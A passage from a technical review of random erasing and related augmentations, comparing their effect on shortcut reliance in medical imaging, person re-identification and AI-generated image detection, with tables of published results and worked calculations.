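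They also reported the AUC, the probability that a network gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. The next table shows the results for X-rays with the moving square, which appeared on every diseased X-ray in training.

| Test X-rays | Trained without shortcut | Ordinary | Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square absent | 0.754 | 0.704 | 0.741 |
| From another institution, no square | 0.737 | 0.688 | 0.730 |
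| Square balanced | 0.752 | 0.554 | 0.584 |

On X-rays without the square, Cutout recovered about 75% of the performance that ordinary training had lost relative to the baseline. It recovered about 86% on X-rays from another institution, but only 15% when the square was balanced. A researcher who had tested only on X-rays without the square would have thought the problem almost solved. Cutout had helped the network learn signs of the disease that carried over to new data, but the network still relied on the square when it was present. The benefit also depended on the shortcut. When the square was in a fixed place, the AUC on X-rays without it was 0.604 with Cutout and 0.599 with ordinary training.

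The results for skin lesions with the moving square seem to contradict each other. The difference in detection fell sharply, from 0.84 to 0.28, yet the AUC with the square balanced rose only from 0.612 to 0.639, still well below the baseline of 0.808. A short calculation suggests that the square still dominated. Suppose that half the test images in each class have a square, and that the network always scores an image with a square above one without. If it compares a malignant lesion with a benign one, there are four equally likely cases:

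- Only the malignant lesion has a square, and the network always ranks the pair correctly.
- Only the benign lesion has a square, and the network always gets it wrong.
- Both have a square, or neither has (two cases), and the network does as well as on images without squares, where its AUC was 0.758.

The expected AUC is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ½ × 0.758 = 0.629, close to the measured 0.639.

How erasing works may explain why the two measures give conflicting results. When a box hides the square on a malignant lesion, the network learns that a lesion can be malignant without a square. This raises detection in images without a square, which narrows the gap with images that have one. But erasing never produces a benign lesion with a square, so the network does not learn that a lesion with a square can be benign. A test should therefore also count false alarms on healthy images that contain the shortcut.

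CutMix does produce images of that kind. If a small piece containing a square is pasted onto a benign lesion, the label stays mostly benign. With the moving square balanced, CutMix reached an AUC of 0.781 on skin lesions and 0.758 on X-rays, close to or above the results of networks trained without the shortcut. On UrbanCars, however, CutMix made networks rely much more on the background. This is probably because a larger piece of background brings more of its original label with it than a small square does. CutMix did not help against the noise, which also covers the whole image.

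### Why heat maps and covered regions mislead

Researchers who cannot change the shortcut itself often use heat maps, or cover part of the image and record whether the model's answer changes. Both methods are harder to interpret than a test with the shortcut reversed.

In the wildlife study by Yujie Zhong and colleagues, Cutout raised the share of the heat map inside the box around the animal from 43.40% to 43.83%. Accuracy fell from 89.76% to 89.03%, a difference of about ten of some 1,400 test pictures. This fall may be due to chance, since repeating some of the training pictures lowered accuracy by twice as much. Erasing only the background raised the share less than Cutout did, to 43.57%, although it never covers the animal. Such small changes in the share are therefore a doubtful measure of reliance on the background.

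A heat map also cannot separate two cues that are in the same place. Li and colleagues point out that the watermark lies on top of the carton, so a heat map centred there looks reasonable. They suggest this may be one reason earlier researchers missed the shortcut.

Covering part of a picture causes a different problem, because the network can react to the cover itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly, even when they covered the least relevant patches first. With half of each picture covered at random, its predictions shifted towards unrelated classes such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. The pattern of black squares seems to have influenced the predictions more than what remained visible. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine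 Learning* (2023) also discusses this bias and warns that replacing pixels with a fixed value does not necessarily remove information.

Jain and colleagues then retrained the ResNet with half the patches blacked out in every training picture. When they covered parts of a test picture, the retrained network was much more likely to keep the answer it gave for the uncovered picture. This robustness to occlusion is useful, but it makes comparisons between networks trained with and without erasing unfair.

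For example, suppose covering the grass lowers the probability of "cow" by 30 percentage points in a network trained without erasing, with 20 points due to the unfamiliar blank and 10 to the missing grass. A network trained with erasing has already seen blanks, so it loses only the 10 points for the grass. Erasing would appear to have cut reliance on grass by two thirds, when that reliance had not changed. The error can also go the other way. If the blank covers the cow, the probability of "cow" may fall less in the network trained with erasing, which would make it appear to rely more on the background.

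Some heat maps have the same fault. LIME, a common method for explaining a network's answers, covers different parts of a picture and records how the answer changes. Jain and colleagues checked its explanations by blacking out the regions LIME ranked as most important. This changed the ordinary ResNet's answers no faster than blacking out random regions did, but LIME's regions mattered more than random ones in the ResNet retrained on blanked pictures. A network trained with erasing may therefore get more sensible heat maps because LIME works better on it, even if its features are no better.

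The colour of the cover matters too. *Enhancing Convolutional Neural Networks for Face Recognition with Occlusion Maps* (2017) argues that a network trained only with black patches would be robust to black patches but not to patches of another shade. The original occlusion test of Random Erasing used the same kind of fill as in training, so its result may overstate the network's robustness to real objects that block the view. *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (2019) discusses the hypothesis that training on partly covered images improves robustness to covering without improving accuracy on uncovered images.

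A fairer test covers the region with something that neither network was trained on, and also covers an irrelevant region of the same size to measure the effect of the cover alone. Replacing the grass with realistic sand is even better, because it leaves no blank. Vision transformers process a picture as a set of patches, so researchers can instead leave patches out without filling the gap. Jain and colleagues found that this largely avoided the bias that covering introduces.

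Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that image classifiers keep using visual cues after their removal. They mostly removed the cues inside the network, not from the picture, so this is weak evidence against erasing. They paired each picture with a version that lacked the cue, such as the same bird without its original background. Then, in one layer at a time, they replaced the network's internal values at the cue's position with those from the other version. Replacing the values in early layers undid most of the cue's effect on the answer. In 86% to 93% of cases, the replacement stopped working in later layers, typically from about 60% of the way through the network, because information about the cue had spread to other positions.

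Wang and Lu's result is more of a problem for heat maps from late layers, which Grad-CAM, the method in the wildlife study, usually produces, than for blanking pixels. In late layers, values at the animal's position may contain information from the background, so a heat map centred on the animal does not prove that the network recognised the animal. The result does not show that blanking pixels fails, because a cue that a box hides completely never enters the network. Wang and Lu also did not test random erasing.

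## How to test on new cameras, datasets and styles

Researchers can reverse a shortcut only if they know what it is. UrbanCars was deliberately built with two known shortcuts, but most real datasets don't come with a list of their shortcuts. Testing on pictures from a different source doesn't require such a list, because new cameras, places and lighting break many links between cue and label at once. But a poor score does not show which cue caused it, and a good score may reflect better intrinsic features as well as less reliance on shortcuts.

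To test random erasing, researchers train two networks on the same dataset, one with erasing and one without, and test both on a second dataset that neither has seen. They then swap the datasets, since a result may hold in only one direction. They also need scores on held-out pictures from the training source, to see whether erasing raises scores on one dataset and lowers them on the other. If they tune the size or frequency of the erased box on the second dataset, it becomes validation data, and they need a third dataset for the final test.

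### Matching people across cameras

Person re-identification means finding pictures of the same person taken by different cameras. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers called a feature vector, and a program ranks the stored pictures by how close their vectors are to the query picture's vector. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top-ranked picture shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) accounts for the whole ranking. If a query has two correct matches, ranked first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/4 at the second, so the average precision is 0.75. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all queries.

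Random erasing has been popular in this field from the start. Zhong and colleagues tested it on three datasets with several kinds of network, and it raised both scores in every comparison. With a 50-layer ResNet trained to classify identities, rank-1 accuracy rose from 83.14% to 85.24% on Market-1501 and from 71.99% to 74.24% on DukeMTMC. On CUHK03, which has less training data, it rose from 30.29% to 41.46%. The 50-layer network seems to have overfitted on CUHK03, because it scored lower than a 34-layer network without erasing (30.29% against 31.57%) but higher with it (41.46% against 40.29%).

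The test and training pictures show different people, so these gains cannot come from memorising individuals. But the same cameras took both sets of pictures. Market-1501 has six cameras, and a network can learn how those six change the look of a coat. This helps it recognise new people only if the same cameras film them. Researchers have since tested random erasing with new cameras and with people who change their clothes. The table shows what differs between training and testing in each kind of test.

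| Test | People | Cameras | Clothes of one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within an ordinary dataset | New | Same | Mostly unchanged |
| On another ordinary dataset | New | New | Mostly unchanged |
| Within a clothing-change dataset | New | Same | Changed |

Clothes are therefore a shortcut only in the last test, because in the other two, a red coat still helps identify the person wearing it.

### Better at home, worse elsewhere

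Luo, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Bag of Tricks and A Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-identification*, added six training techniques one at a time to a 50-layer ResNet. The first was warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training. The second was random erasing, so comparing the results before and after that step isolates its effect. They also trained the network on either Market-1501 or DukeMTMC (Market and Duke in the table) with every technique except erasing, and tested it on the other dataset. The table shows both comparisons.

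| Trained on → tested on | Recipe | Rank-1 without erasing | Rank-1 with erasing | mAP without erasing | mAP with erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market → Market | Warm-up only | 88.7% | 91.3% | 75.2% | 79.3% |
| Duke → Duke | Warm-up only | 80.6% | 81.5% | 65.1% | 68.3% |
| Market → Duke | Warm-up only | 26.3% | 21.5% | 14.1% | 10.2% |
| Duke → Market | Warm-up only | 39.7% | 32.5% | 17.4% | 13.5% |
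| Market → Duke | Full | 41.4% | 27.5% | 25.7% | 15.0% |
| Duke → Market | Full | 54.3% | 47.4% | 25.5% | 21.4% |

Erasing improved all four scores when models were tested on the dataset they were trained on, and lowered all eight when they were tested on the other dataset. Luo and colleagues report no measure of variation between runs, but the losses are large. DukeMTMC has 2,228 query pictures, so the drop from 41.4% to 27.5% means the model ranked the wrong person first for about 310 more queries.

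Random erasing also reduced the benefit of the other techniques on new datasets. The starting network, with none of the six techniques, had a rank-1 accuracy of 24.4% when trained on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC. Adding all six raised this by 3.1 points, while adding all but erasing raised it by 17.0. In the other direction, the gains were 13.2 points with erasing and 20.1 without it. A researcher who chose techniques by their scores on the training source would have kept random erasing and lost most of the improvement in the first direction and a third of it in the second.

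Two other groups found the same pattern. Zhou, Yang and colleagues tested a 50-layer ResNet and OSNet, a network designed for re-identification, in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (2021). Gong, Zeng and colleagues used the full recipe of Luo and colleagues with re-ranking, which reorders the matches after the first search, in *A Person Re-identification Data Augmentation Method with Adversarial Defense Effect* (2021).

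| Network | Market → Duke, without erasing | Market → Duke, with erasing | Duke → Market, without erasing | Duke → Market, with erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Zhou and colleagues) | 35.4% | 27.8% | 45.2% | 38.5% |
| OSNet (Zhou and colleagues) | 44.7% | 36.2% | 52.2% | 49.1% |
| Full recipe, re-ranked (Gong and colleagues) | 45.5% | 33.6% | 58.2% | 51.6% |

Erasing lowered all six of these rank-1 accuracies. *Cross-Domain Ensemble Distillation for Domain Generalization* (2022) also reports that random erasing failed to improve re-identification on unseen data. The evidence against erasing is unusually consistent for this task, although most of these figures come from the same pair of datasets. Researchers who want to repeat the test may need another pair, because DukeMTMC has been withdrawn.

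### From photographs to paintings and sketches

The PACS benchmark tests how well a model handles a new style. It has 9,991 pictures of seven classes, such as dogs, in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Zhou and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on three styles and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each style.

| Training | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
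|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.0% | 75.9% | 96.0% | 69.2% | 79.5% |
| Cutout | 74.9% | 74.9% | 95.9% | 67.7% | 78.3% |
| CutMix | 74.6% | 71.8% | 95.6% | 65.3% | 76.8% |
| DropBlock | 76.4% | 75.4% | 95.9% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Style mixing | 84.1% | 78.8% | 96.1% | 75.9% | 83.7% |

Cutout lowered accuracy by about two points on art paintings and one or two on cartoons and sketches, and hardly changed it on photographs. These losses are much smaller than those in re-identification. They may slightly overstate the harm, because Zhou and colleagues took the settings from the papers that introduced each method. DeVries and Taylor had found that the best size for a Cutout square varied between datasets, so a square tuned for PACS might do better. CutMix did worse than Cutout on all four styles.

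Style mixing, which Zhou and colleagues call MixStyle, changes the whole picture at once. It works on the feature maps inside the network. For every detector, the method computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the responses to one picture, and does the same for a second picture. It then draws a number λ between 0 and 1 and computes

μ_mix = λμ₁ + (1 − λ)μ₂ and σ_mix = λσ₁ + (1 − λ)σ₂

and replaces each response x to the first picture with μ_mix + σ_mix × (x − μ₁)/σ₁.

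Suppose a detector's responses to a photograph of a dog have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, while its responses to a sketch have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 0.25, the mixed mean is 1.75 and the mixed standard deviation is 1.25. A response of 6 to the photograph is one standard deviation above the mean, so it becomes 1.75 + 1.25 = 3. The detector still responds most strongly in the same places, so the outline of the dog remains, but the level and contrast of the responses lie between those of the photograph and the sketch.

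These statistics carry much of a picture's style in the early layers, whereas the last block holds more information about the class. Zhou and colleagues paired pictures at random and got 82.8% on PACS by mixing the statistics in the first three of the four blocks. Mixing them in all four gave 75.6%, which is worse than ordinary training. The 83.7% in the table comes from a version that always pairs pictures of different styles.

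The method also helped in re-identification, where erasing had done harm. For the 50-layer ResNet, it raised rank-1 accuracy from 35.4% to 43.3% in tests on DukeMTMC and from 45.2% to 53.0% in tests on Market-1501. Zhou and colleagues argue that dropping parts of the feature maps mainly encourages a network to find patterns that separate the classes, and does nothing to prepare it for unfamiliar styles. The same reasoning applies to Cutout, because the rest of the photograph keeps its colours and textures when a square is removed.

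Sketches contain little colour or texture, so a network needs to recognise shapes to do well on them. Cutout is unlikely to help much with that, since it barely changed networks' preference for texture over shape in the ImageNet experiment by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith.

### Recent networks

Luo, Zhou and Gong each trained on one dataset at a time. To test whether more varied training data would solve the problem, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained on three datasets together and tested on Market-1501 in *Generalizable Person Re-identification via Balancing Alignment and Uniformity*. Random erasing still lowered the scores, and lowered them further when applied to a larger share of the pictures. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions, also lowered the scores, but random colour changes to the whole picture did not. Combining erasing with RandAugment caused the same kind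 of loss in a vision transformer and in a small network for mobile devices.

They also measured how the feature vectors were arranged. All the vectors have length 1, so each one is a point on a sphere. Alignment measures how close together the pictures of one person lie. Uniformity measures how evenly all the pictures spread over the sphere, and its formula is

log of the average of e^(−2d²)

where d is the distance between two pictures and the average runs over pairs of pictures. A lower value means a more even spread. Two vectors at right angles have d² = 2 and contribute e^(−4) = 0.018 to the average, while two at an angle of 60° have d² = 1 and contribute e^(−2) = 0.135, over seven times as much. Crowded vectors therefore give a high value.

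With more augmentation, the vectors for pictures of the same person moved closer together, but the vectors as a whole also became more crowded, especially on the unseen dataset. Cho and colleagues conclude that the network relies on a few dominant cues that survive the augmentation and makes little use of subtler ones. This may do no harm when the set of classes is fixed, but a re-identification network has to distinguish people who weren't in its training data, and a subtler cue may be the one that separates two of them.

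To fix this, they trained on the original pictures in the usual way and added the losses in the table for the altered pictures. The alterations combined erasing with cropping, flipping, RandAugment and colour changes. Each score is an average over three unseen datasets.

| Use of the altered pictures | mAP | Rank-1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 56.7% |
| Classify them by identity | 37.7% | 52.5% |
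| Pull them towards originals of the same person | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| The same, and spread all pictures evenly | 50.1% | 62.7% |
| The same, and also spread each source dataset evenly | 52.3% | 65.7% |

The third row does not fit the crowding explanation well. Pulling pictures of the same person together does not directly reduce crowding, yet it was enough to turn a loss of 4.4 points of mAP into a gain of 4.1. The harm may therefore depend less on crowding than on training a network to identify a person from a damaged picture. The pulling loss also gave less weight to altered pictures whose nearest neighbours no longer matched those of the original, which limits the influence of the most damaged ones.

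With all of these losses in place, erasing helped slightly. In a separate comparison, using it as the only augmentation raised mAP from 46.1% to 47.2% and rank-1 accuracy from 59.0% to 60.6%. Colour changes alone gave 50.1% and 63.0%, and adding erasing to them raised mAP by only another 0.6 points. So erasing can help on new cameras, but the user needs to change the training objective as well.

Li, Gong and Zhang (2026) made the most recent comparison in *Multi-Grained Vision-Language Alignment for Domain Generalized Person Re-Identification*. Their network builds on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and learns separate descriptions of the head, upper body and legs. They trained it with and without random cropping and random erasing, separately on Market-1501 and on MSMT17, a larger dataset with 15 cameras.

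| Trained on → tested on | mAP with both | mAP with neither | Rank-1 with both | Rank-1 with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market → MSMT17 | 25.9% | 27.6% | 55.1% | 56.8% |
| MSMT17 → Market | 57.4% | 59.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |

Leaving out both augmentations helped in each direction, and the final model uses neither. The differences are much smaller than in 2019, perhaps because CLIP had already learned from a huge variety of pictures. The experiment does not isolate the effect of erasing, since cropping may have caused some or all of the loss, or may have offset part of the harm from erasing. The 2019 result isolates erasing better, because Luo and colleagues kept random cropping when they removed erasing.

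### When people change their clothes

The strongest result in favour of erasing comes from a test with the same cameras but different clothes. In *Semantic-guided Pixel Sampling for Cloth-Changing Person Re-identification*, Shu, Li and colleagues (2021) used PRCC, a dataset of 221 people filmed by three cameras. They trained on 150 of the people and tested on the other 71, searching for each person in different clothes.

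| Training | Rank-1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36.3% | 33.7% |
| Baseline with random erasing | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| Baseline with swapped clothing pixels | 62.2% | 56.6% |
| Swapped pixels and a consistency loss | 65.8% | 61.2% |
| Swapped pixels, consistency loss and random erasing | 67.7% | 62.3% |

A gain of 10.2 points is large, and clothing is a shortcut here because it identifies people in the training pictures but not in the test pictures. How much the gain proves depends on the baseline, which seems to have been a fair one without erasing. Shu and colleagues list only random cropping and flipping as augmentations, although they built the baseline on the recipe of Luo and colleagues, which normally includes erasing.

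The baseline without erasing was also rather weak. PCB, an older method that divides the body into horizontal strips, reached 41.8% on the same test. Shu and colleagues list another network, built on Luo's code and trained on the head and body, that reached 45.4%, almost as much as the baseline with erasing. They don't explain why it did so much better than the baseline without erasing. If that network kept the erasing from the original recipe, its result is consistent with that of the baseline with erasing. If it didn't, some other difference in training added nine points, and erasing might add less to a well-tuned network.

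Even a reliable gain would not show that the network relied less on clothes, since it may only have learned more about the face, hair and build. To test whether it relied less on clothes, one could change only the clothes in a test picture and measure how far the feature vector moves.

Shu and colleagues used such changes for training. A program found the upper clothes and trousers in each picture and replaced their pixels with pixels from other people's clothes, without changing the identity label. The consistency loss penalised any difference between the feature vectors before and after the swap. Swapping pixels alone raised rank-1 accuracy by 25.9 points, two and a half times the gain from erasing. Erasing can hide a person's coat but can't show the network the same person in a different one. Once training included swapped clothes and the consistency loss, erasing added only 1.9 points.

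He and Wan (2026), in *MSP-ReID*, also found a small gain when they added erasing to a baseline that already trains the network to keep clothing information out of its features. They erased pixels only inside the clothes and always left some of them visible to preserve the body's shape. Rank-1 accuracy rose from 55.2% to 56.7% on PRCC and from 81.4% to 82.4% on VC-Clothes, another clothing-change dataset. Because they erased within a chosen region, these results are not evidence about boxes placed at random.

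The same study illustrates how one shortcut can replace another. He and Wan argue that suppressing clothing makes networks rely more on the head, where hair is easier to use than the face but, like clothing, can change. Generating pictures of each person with short, medium and long hair raised the PRCC baseline from 55.2% to 61.0%, almost four times the gain from erasing clothes. A random box over a person's head hides hair and face together, so it does little to make the network use the face instead of the hair.

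### Why the results point in opposite directions

Luo and colleagues suggest that erasing makes the network learn more about the training source and do worse on others. Their scores did rise on familiar cameras and fall on new ones, but the suggestion mostly restates this pattern. They did not measure what the network had learned about the cameras.

Li, Gong and Zhang attribute the lower scores to lost detail. Their network matches parts of the body with descriptions, and an erased box or a crop can remove a part it needs to match. They did not test this separately, and it cannot be the full explanation, because scores fell further in 2019 and 2021 for networks without this matching. If erasing prevented networks from learning the details of a person's appearance, it should also have lowered scores on the training source, but it raised them. The explanation therefore works only if the lost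 details matter mainly on new cameras.

Cho and colleagues propose a similar explanation, the only one here with a direct experimental test. They varied the amount of erasing and measured the crowding. When they added losses that counteract the crowding, erasing stopped doing harm. This supports the view that the training objective matters. It is weaker evidence that the network lost subtle cues, because nobody identified a cue that it had stopped using, and the pulling loss alone reversed the harm from the combined augmentations.

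Shu and colleagues suggest that one reason erasing did worse than swapping clothing pixels is that erased boxes contain a few particular values not found in real pictures, so training and test pictures differ. They did not compare different fills. Other results count against the unnatural fill being the main cause of the harm on new cameras. Luo and colleagues filled the box with the average colour of the picture and Zhou and colleagues used random values, and both found losses. Erasing also improves scores on test pictures from the training source, even though those pictures have no boxes either.

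The contrast between clothes and cameras may also be due to how much of the image each cue covers. Clothing is a partly local shortcut, because an erased box can hide much of a jacket and leave the head visible. Camera style, such as colour balance and sharpness, is spread across the whole image. Erasing should therefore reduce reliance on clothing more than reliance on camera style.

Methods that alter the whole picture give this idea some indirect support. Besides style mixing and random colour changes, Gong and colleagues tested a method that turns 5% of the training pictures grey. Without erasing, it raised rank-1 accuracy from 45.5% to 48.2% on DukeMTMC and from 58.2% to 65.0% on Market-1501. Erasing alone lowered accuracy to 33.6% and 51.6%, and adding the grey pictures raised it to 37.8% and 55.4%, which recovered about a third of the loss on DukeMTMC and over half of it on Market-1501.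 Colour evidently matters when the cameras change, and random erasing does little to vary it.

Camera style is spread across the whole image, which would explain why erasing doesn't help on new cameras, but not why it does harm. In the two-cue calculation, hiding the intrinsic cue while the shortcut stayed visible made the shortcut more useful to learn. Similarly, erasing a box that sometimes covers a rucksack or a pair of shoes could make a network depend more on colours as the training cameras record them. This is a guess from a simple model, and none of these re-identification studies tested it.

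The six cameras of Market-1501 would make it fairly easy to test erasing on a new camera. Researchers could train networks with and without erasing on pictures from five of the cameras, then search for new people in pictures from the sixth. The dataset and general filming conditions would stay the same, so if erasing lowered accuracy, the change of camera would be the likely cause. Researchers could then repeat the test with the sixth camera's colours adjusted to match the others, to measure how much of the drop came from colour.

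## Erasing in detectors of generated and manipulated images

A detector of generated images has to label each picture as real or fake. A generated cow can look just like a photographed one, so the useful evidence is often a trace of the program that made the picture, such as a regular pattern too faint to see. This trace is the intrinsic feature, and the cow is a possible shortcut. The roles were reversed in the tests on new cameras, where the network had to recognise a person and the faint marks left by the camera interfered. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection*, a review by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a training set whose real pictures all show cars and whose generated ones all show faces. A network trained on it would learn to tell cars from faces.

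File formats can be shortcuts too. Xu and colleagues describe DIRE, a detector that at first seemed robust. It was trained on real images saved as JPEGs and generated images saved as PNGs. Later work found that it relied heavily on JPEG compression artifacts.

A genuine trace of generation can still be a shortcut if only one generator leaves it. According to Xu and colleagues, ordinary classifiers are almost perfect on pictures from the generator they were trained on but often fail on pictures from other kinds, because they memorise that generator's fingerprint. To catch fakes from future generators, a detector needs to use traces that many generators share.

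### Where the evidence is

In a fully generated picture, the trace can be everywhere, like the noise mask on CIFAR-10, so a box hides only part of it. The trace can survive even when nothing recognisable remains. *MLEP* (2025) describes a detector that measures how varied the pixels are within tiny neighbourhoods. It worked best on pictures that had been cut into patches two pixels wide and shuffled. Random erasing should suit fully generated pictures, since a box can hide a face or an object without removing the evidence.

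Manipulated faces are different because a real photograph may surround the altered part. *What makes fake images detectable?* (2020) found that classifiers tended to use the background in fully generated pictures but the face in manipulated ones. The altered area can be very small. In *RLDF* (2026), a benchmark of partly altered faces, the detector Xception had an AUC of 0.95 when the whole face was altered, 0.91 for the mouth alone, 0.84 for the nose and 0.75 for the eyes. If erasing covers the altered mouth, the rest of the picture is authentic but is still labelled "fake". The network can then reduce its error only by using another difference between real and fake files, such as compression.

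Editing one part of an image can also leave traces across the whole image. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) studied inpainting, in which a program regenerates one part of a photograph. These programs often pass the whole photograph through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds it, and this slightly changes the background too. Detectors were almost perfect even when the edit covered less than 5% of the picture. When the researchers restored the original background, accuracy on these small edits fell by 44 percentage points, to chance.

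For a user who wants to find the edit itself, the background trace is therefore a diffuse shortcut, and the edit is a local intrinsic feature. This is the worst combination for random erasing because, by the two-cue calculation, erasing makes the background trace more useful to learn.

### Erasing facial parts and patches

Some detectors of manipulated faces train on images with a specific part of the face erased. A separate program first finds landmarks, which are points such as the corners of the eyes and points along the outline of the lips. The training program then picks a part of the face at random and covers it. *Hybrid Transformer Network for Deepfake Detection* (2022) uses 81 landmarks for this, and trains a second model with two randomly placed squares cut out instead.

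For their entry in a detection competition, described in *Data-Driven Deepfake Image Detection Method*, Zhu, Nan and Lian (2024) used 68 facial landmarks to locate eyebrows, eyes, noses or lips and fill them with random colours, each time with a probability of 0.5. Every version of their main network included this step, so their scores don't isolate its effect. Adding ordinary Cutout to one version changed the score from 0.9692 to 0.9679, a difference too small to mean much. They also call the altered pictures "negative samples". If that means they labelled the erased faces as fakes, a missing eye would have become evidence of forgery, whereas random erasing keeps each image's original label.

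Like Hide-and-Seek, patch masking covers randomly chosen cells of a grid, here with zeros, so it doesn't need landmarks. A 224 × 224 picture has 784 patches of 8 × 8 pixels, and masking 15% removes 118 of them. Pixel masking does the same with single pixels.

### Frequency masking, step by step

Frequency masking can remove a pattern that runs through the whole picture, because it erases some of the waves that add up to the picture instead of a region. Slow waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, and fast ones the fine detail. For each training picture of height H and width W, the program does the following:

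1. It applies a Fourier transform, which turns the H × W pixels into an H × W grid of numbers F(u, v). Each number gives the strength and position of one wave.
2. It takes either the entire grid or one band of it, such as the coarse or the fine waves.
3. It picks a random share r of the numbers, usually 15%, and sets them to zero.
4. It reverses the transform, which gives a picture with every region still visible but some waves missing or weakened everywhere.
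5. It trains the detector on this picture with the original label, "real" or "fake".

The detector sees unmasked pictures when in use.

A row of eight pixels shows how erasing a frequency differs from erasing a box. Suppose a generator adds a faint alternation to a plain grey area, so the values run 102, 98, 102, 98 and so on. The Fourier transform of this row has only two nonzero values, F(0) = 800 for the average brightness and F(4) = 16 for the alternation. Setting F(4) to zero makes all eight pixels 100. Covering two of the pixels would leave the alternation in the other six.

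With the alternation gone, the network has to use other features to classify the picture as fake, which is useful if only one generator produces the alternation. But frequency masking has the opposite weakness to erasing a box. A small, sharp mark, such as a hospital tag, is made up of many waves, so removing some leaves the mark recognisable.

### Spatial, frequency and geometric changes compared

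Doloriel, Ullah and colleagues published the main comparison in *Towards Sustainable Universal Deepfake Detection with Frequency-Domain Masking* (December 2025). They trained a 50-layer ResNet on 720,000 pictures from the dataset for ProGAN, an early generator. They tested it on 19 sets of pictures, one from ProGAN and 18 from other sources, including other early generators, face swaps, and diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step. All versions of the training, including the one without masking, augmented the pictures with random flips and crops, and blurred or compressed a tenth of them.

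mAP is the average precision in ranking fakes above real pictures, averaged over the 19 sets. The 2025 paper plots the scores for pixel masking, patch masking and rotation but does not give the numbers. *Frequency Masking for Universal Deepfake Detection* (Doloriel and Cheung, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives the numbers for two of the three.

| Change to the training pictures | mAP, 2024 | mAP, 2025 | AUC, 2025 |
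|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 85.9% | 85.1% | 0.830 |
| Pixel masking, 15% | 75.1% | – | – |
| Patch masking, 15% | 86.1% | – | – |
| Frequency masking, 15% | 88.2% | 88.1% | 0.887 |
| Shifting by up to 15% | – | 87.4% | 0.875 |
| Shifting and rotation | – | 87.2% | 0.871 |
| Shifting and frequency masking | – | 90.5% | 0.906 |
| All three | – | 87.0% | 0.868 |

Patch masking, the method closest to random erasing, gained only 0.2 points over no masking. This would be expected if the main shortcut was ProGAN's own trace, which remains between the patches. Pixel masking lowered performance by more than ten points, probably because scattered black pixels hide a faint trace. In the 2025 paper, patch masking again did better than pixel masking, but rotation and shifting did better than both.

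Frequency masking raised mAP by three points in 2025. The score improved on 16 of the 19 sets, stayed at 100% on ProGAN, and fell on two. Almost a third of the average gain came from the DALL-E mini set, where the score rose from 62.0% to 79.7%. The benefit also depends on the detector. In the 2024 paper, adding frequency masking to a CLIP-based detector raised mAP only from 88.6% to 89.3%.

The figures for individual sets are less reliable than the average. Both papers report results for an unmasked ResNet, apparently trained with the same recipe, but it scored 89.0% on the set of face swaps in 2024 and 76.8% in 2025. The masked network scored 79.1% both times, so masking appears to hurt performance on face swaps in the first paper and help slightly in the second.

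Doloriel and colleagues also chose the amount of masking by the average score on the test sets, so the 88.1% score is probably a little too high. Masking 30% of the waves gave 87.2%, still above no masking, but masking 50% gave 85.3% and masking 70% gave 83.9%.

They then masked 15% of one band at a time. Masking the low band gave an mAP of 87.1%, the middle band 85.5% and the high band 83.6%. They conclude that coarse waves carry potential shortcuts, and that masking the fine ones removes evidence the detector needs. Their formulas don't support that reading. In a Fourier transform as they write it, the coarse waves are at both ends of the index range and the finest are in the middle, at H/2. Their low band (0 to H/4) and high band (3H/4 to H) are therefore near mirror images, and both hold coarse waves. If the program first moves the coarsest wave to the centre of the grid, as many do,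 both bands hold fine waves but still mirror each other. Unless the code departs from the formulas, something other than the coarseness of the waves must explain the 3.5-point difference between the two bands.

The bands also differ in size. For a 224 × 224 picture, 15% of the low or high band is 470 numbers, while 15% of the whole grid is 7,526. The result for the whole grid doesn't depend on where the bands lie, so it is safer to use.

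### Other tests of masking

*Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) reports much heavier patch masking. On GenImage, a benchmark of generated pictures, the detector did best when 60% to 80% of each picture was masked in training. A detector can tolerate losing that much if every patch contains the trace of generation. On a second benchmark, with ProGAN training pictures, the lowest amount of masking worked best, which the paper attributes to the smaller size and lower quality of those pictures. The useful amount of masking therefore varies greatly with the training data.

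*All Patches Matter, More Patches Better* (2025) compared removing random patches from a fake picture to replacing them with the matching patches of a real picture, with the rest of the training method the same. Removal did worse at the rates tested, possibly because it leaves a picture that no longer looks like a normal input. The comparison isolates the effect of the replacement, but measuring the benefit of removal itself would require a detector trained with neither.

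*Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) uses a similar exchange, swapping a random rectangle between matched real and synthetic pictures so that synthetic patches make up 10% to 90% of the result. This resembles CutMix, except that the two pictures match and the surroundings provide few clues about which parts are synthetic.

Erasing is also sometimes tested only as part of a larger set of augmentations, which doesn't isolate its effect. Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, tested three sets of augmentations with four networks, each time on generators newer than those in training. The heaviest set listed "dropout" alongside cropping, colour changes, noise, blurring and rotation. It had an average AUC of 0.901, compared with 0.933 for a milder set that imitated the repeated compression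 of pictures on social media. The two sets differed in too many other ways for the difference in AUC to be attributed to dropout.

### Compression survives the box

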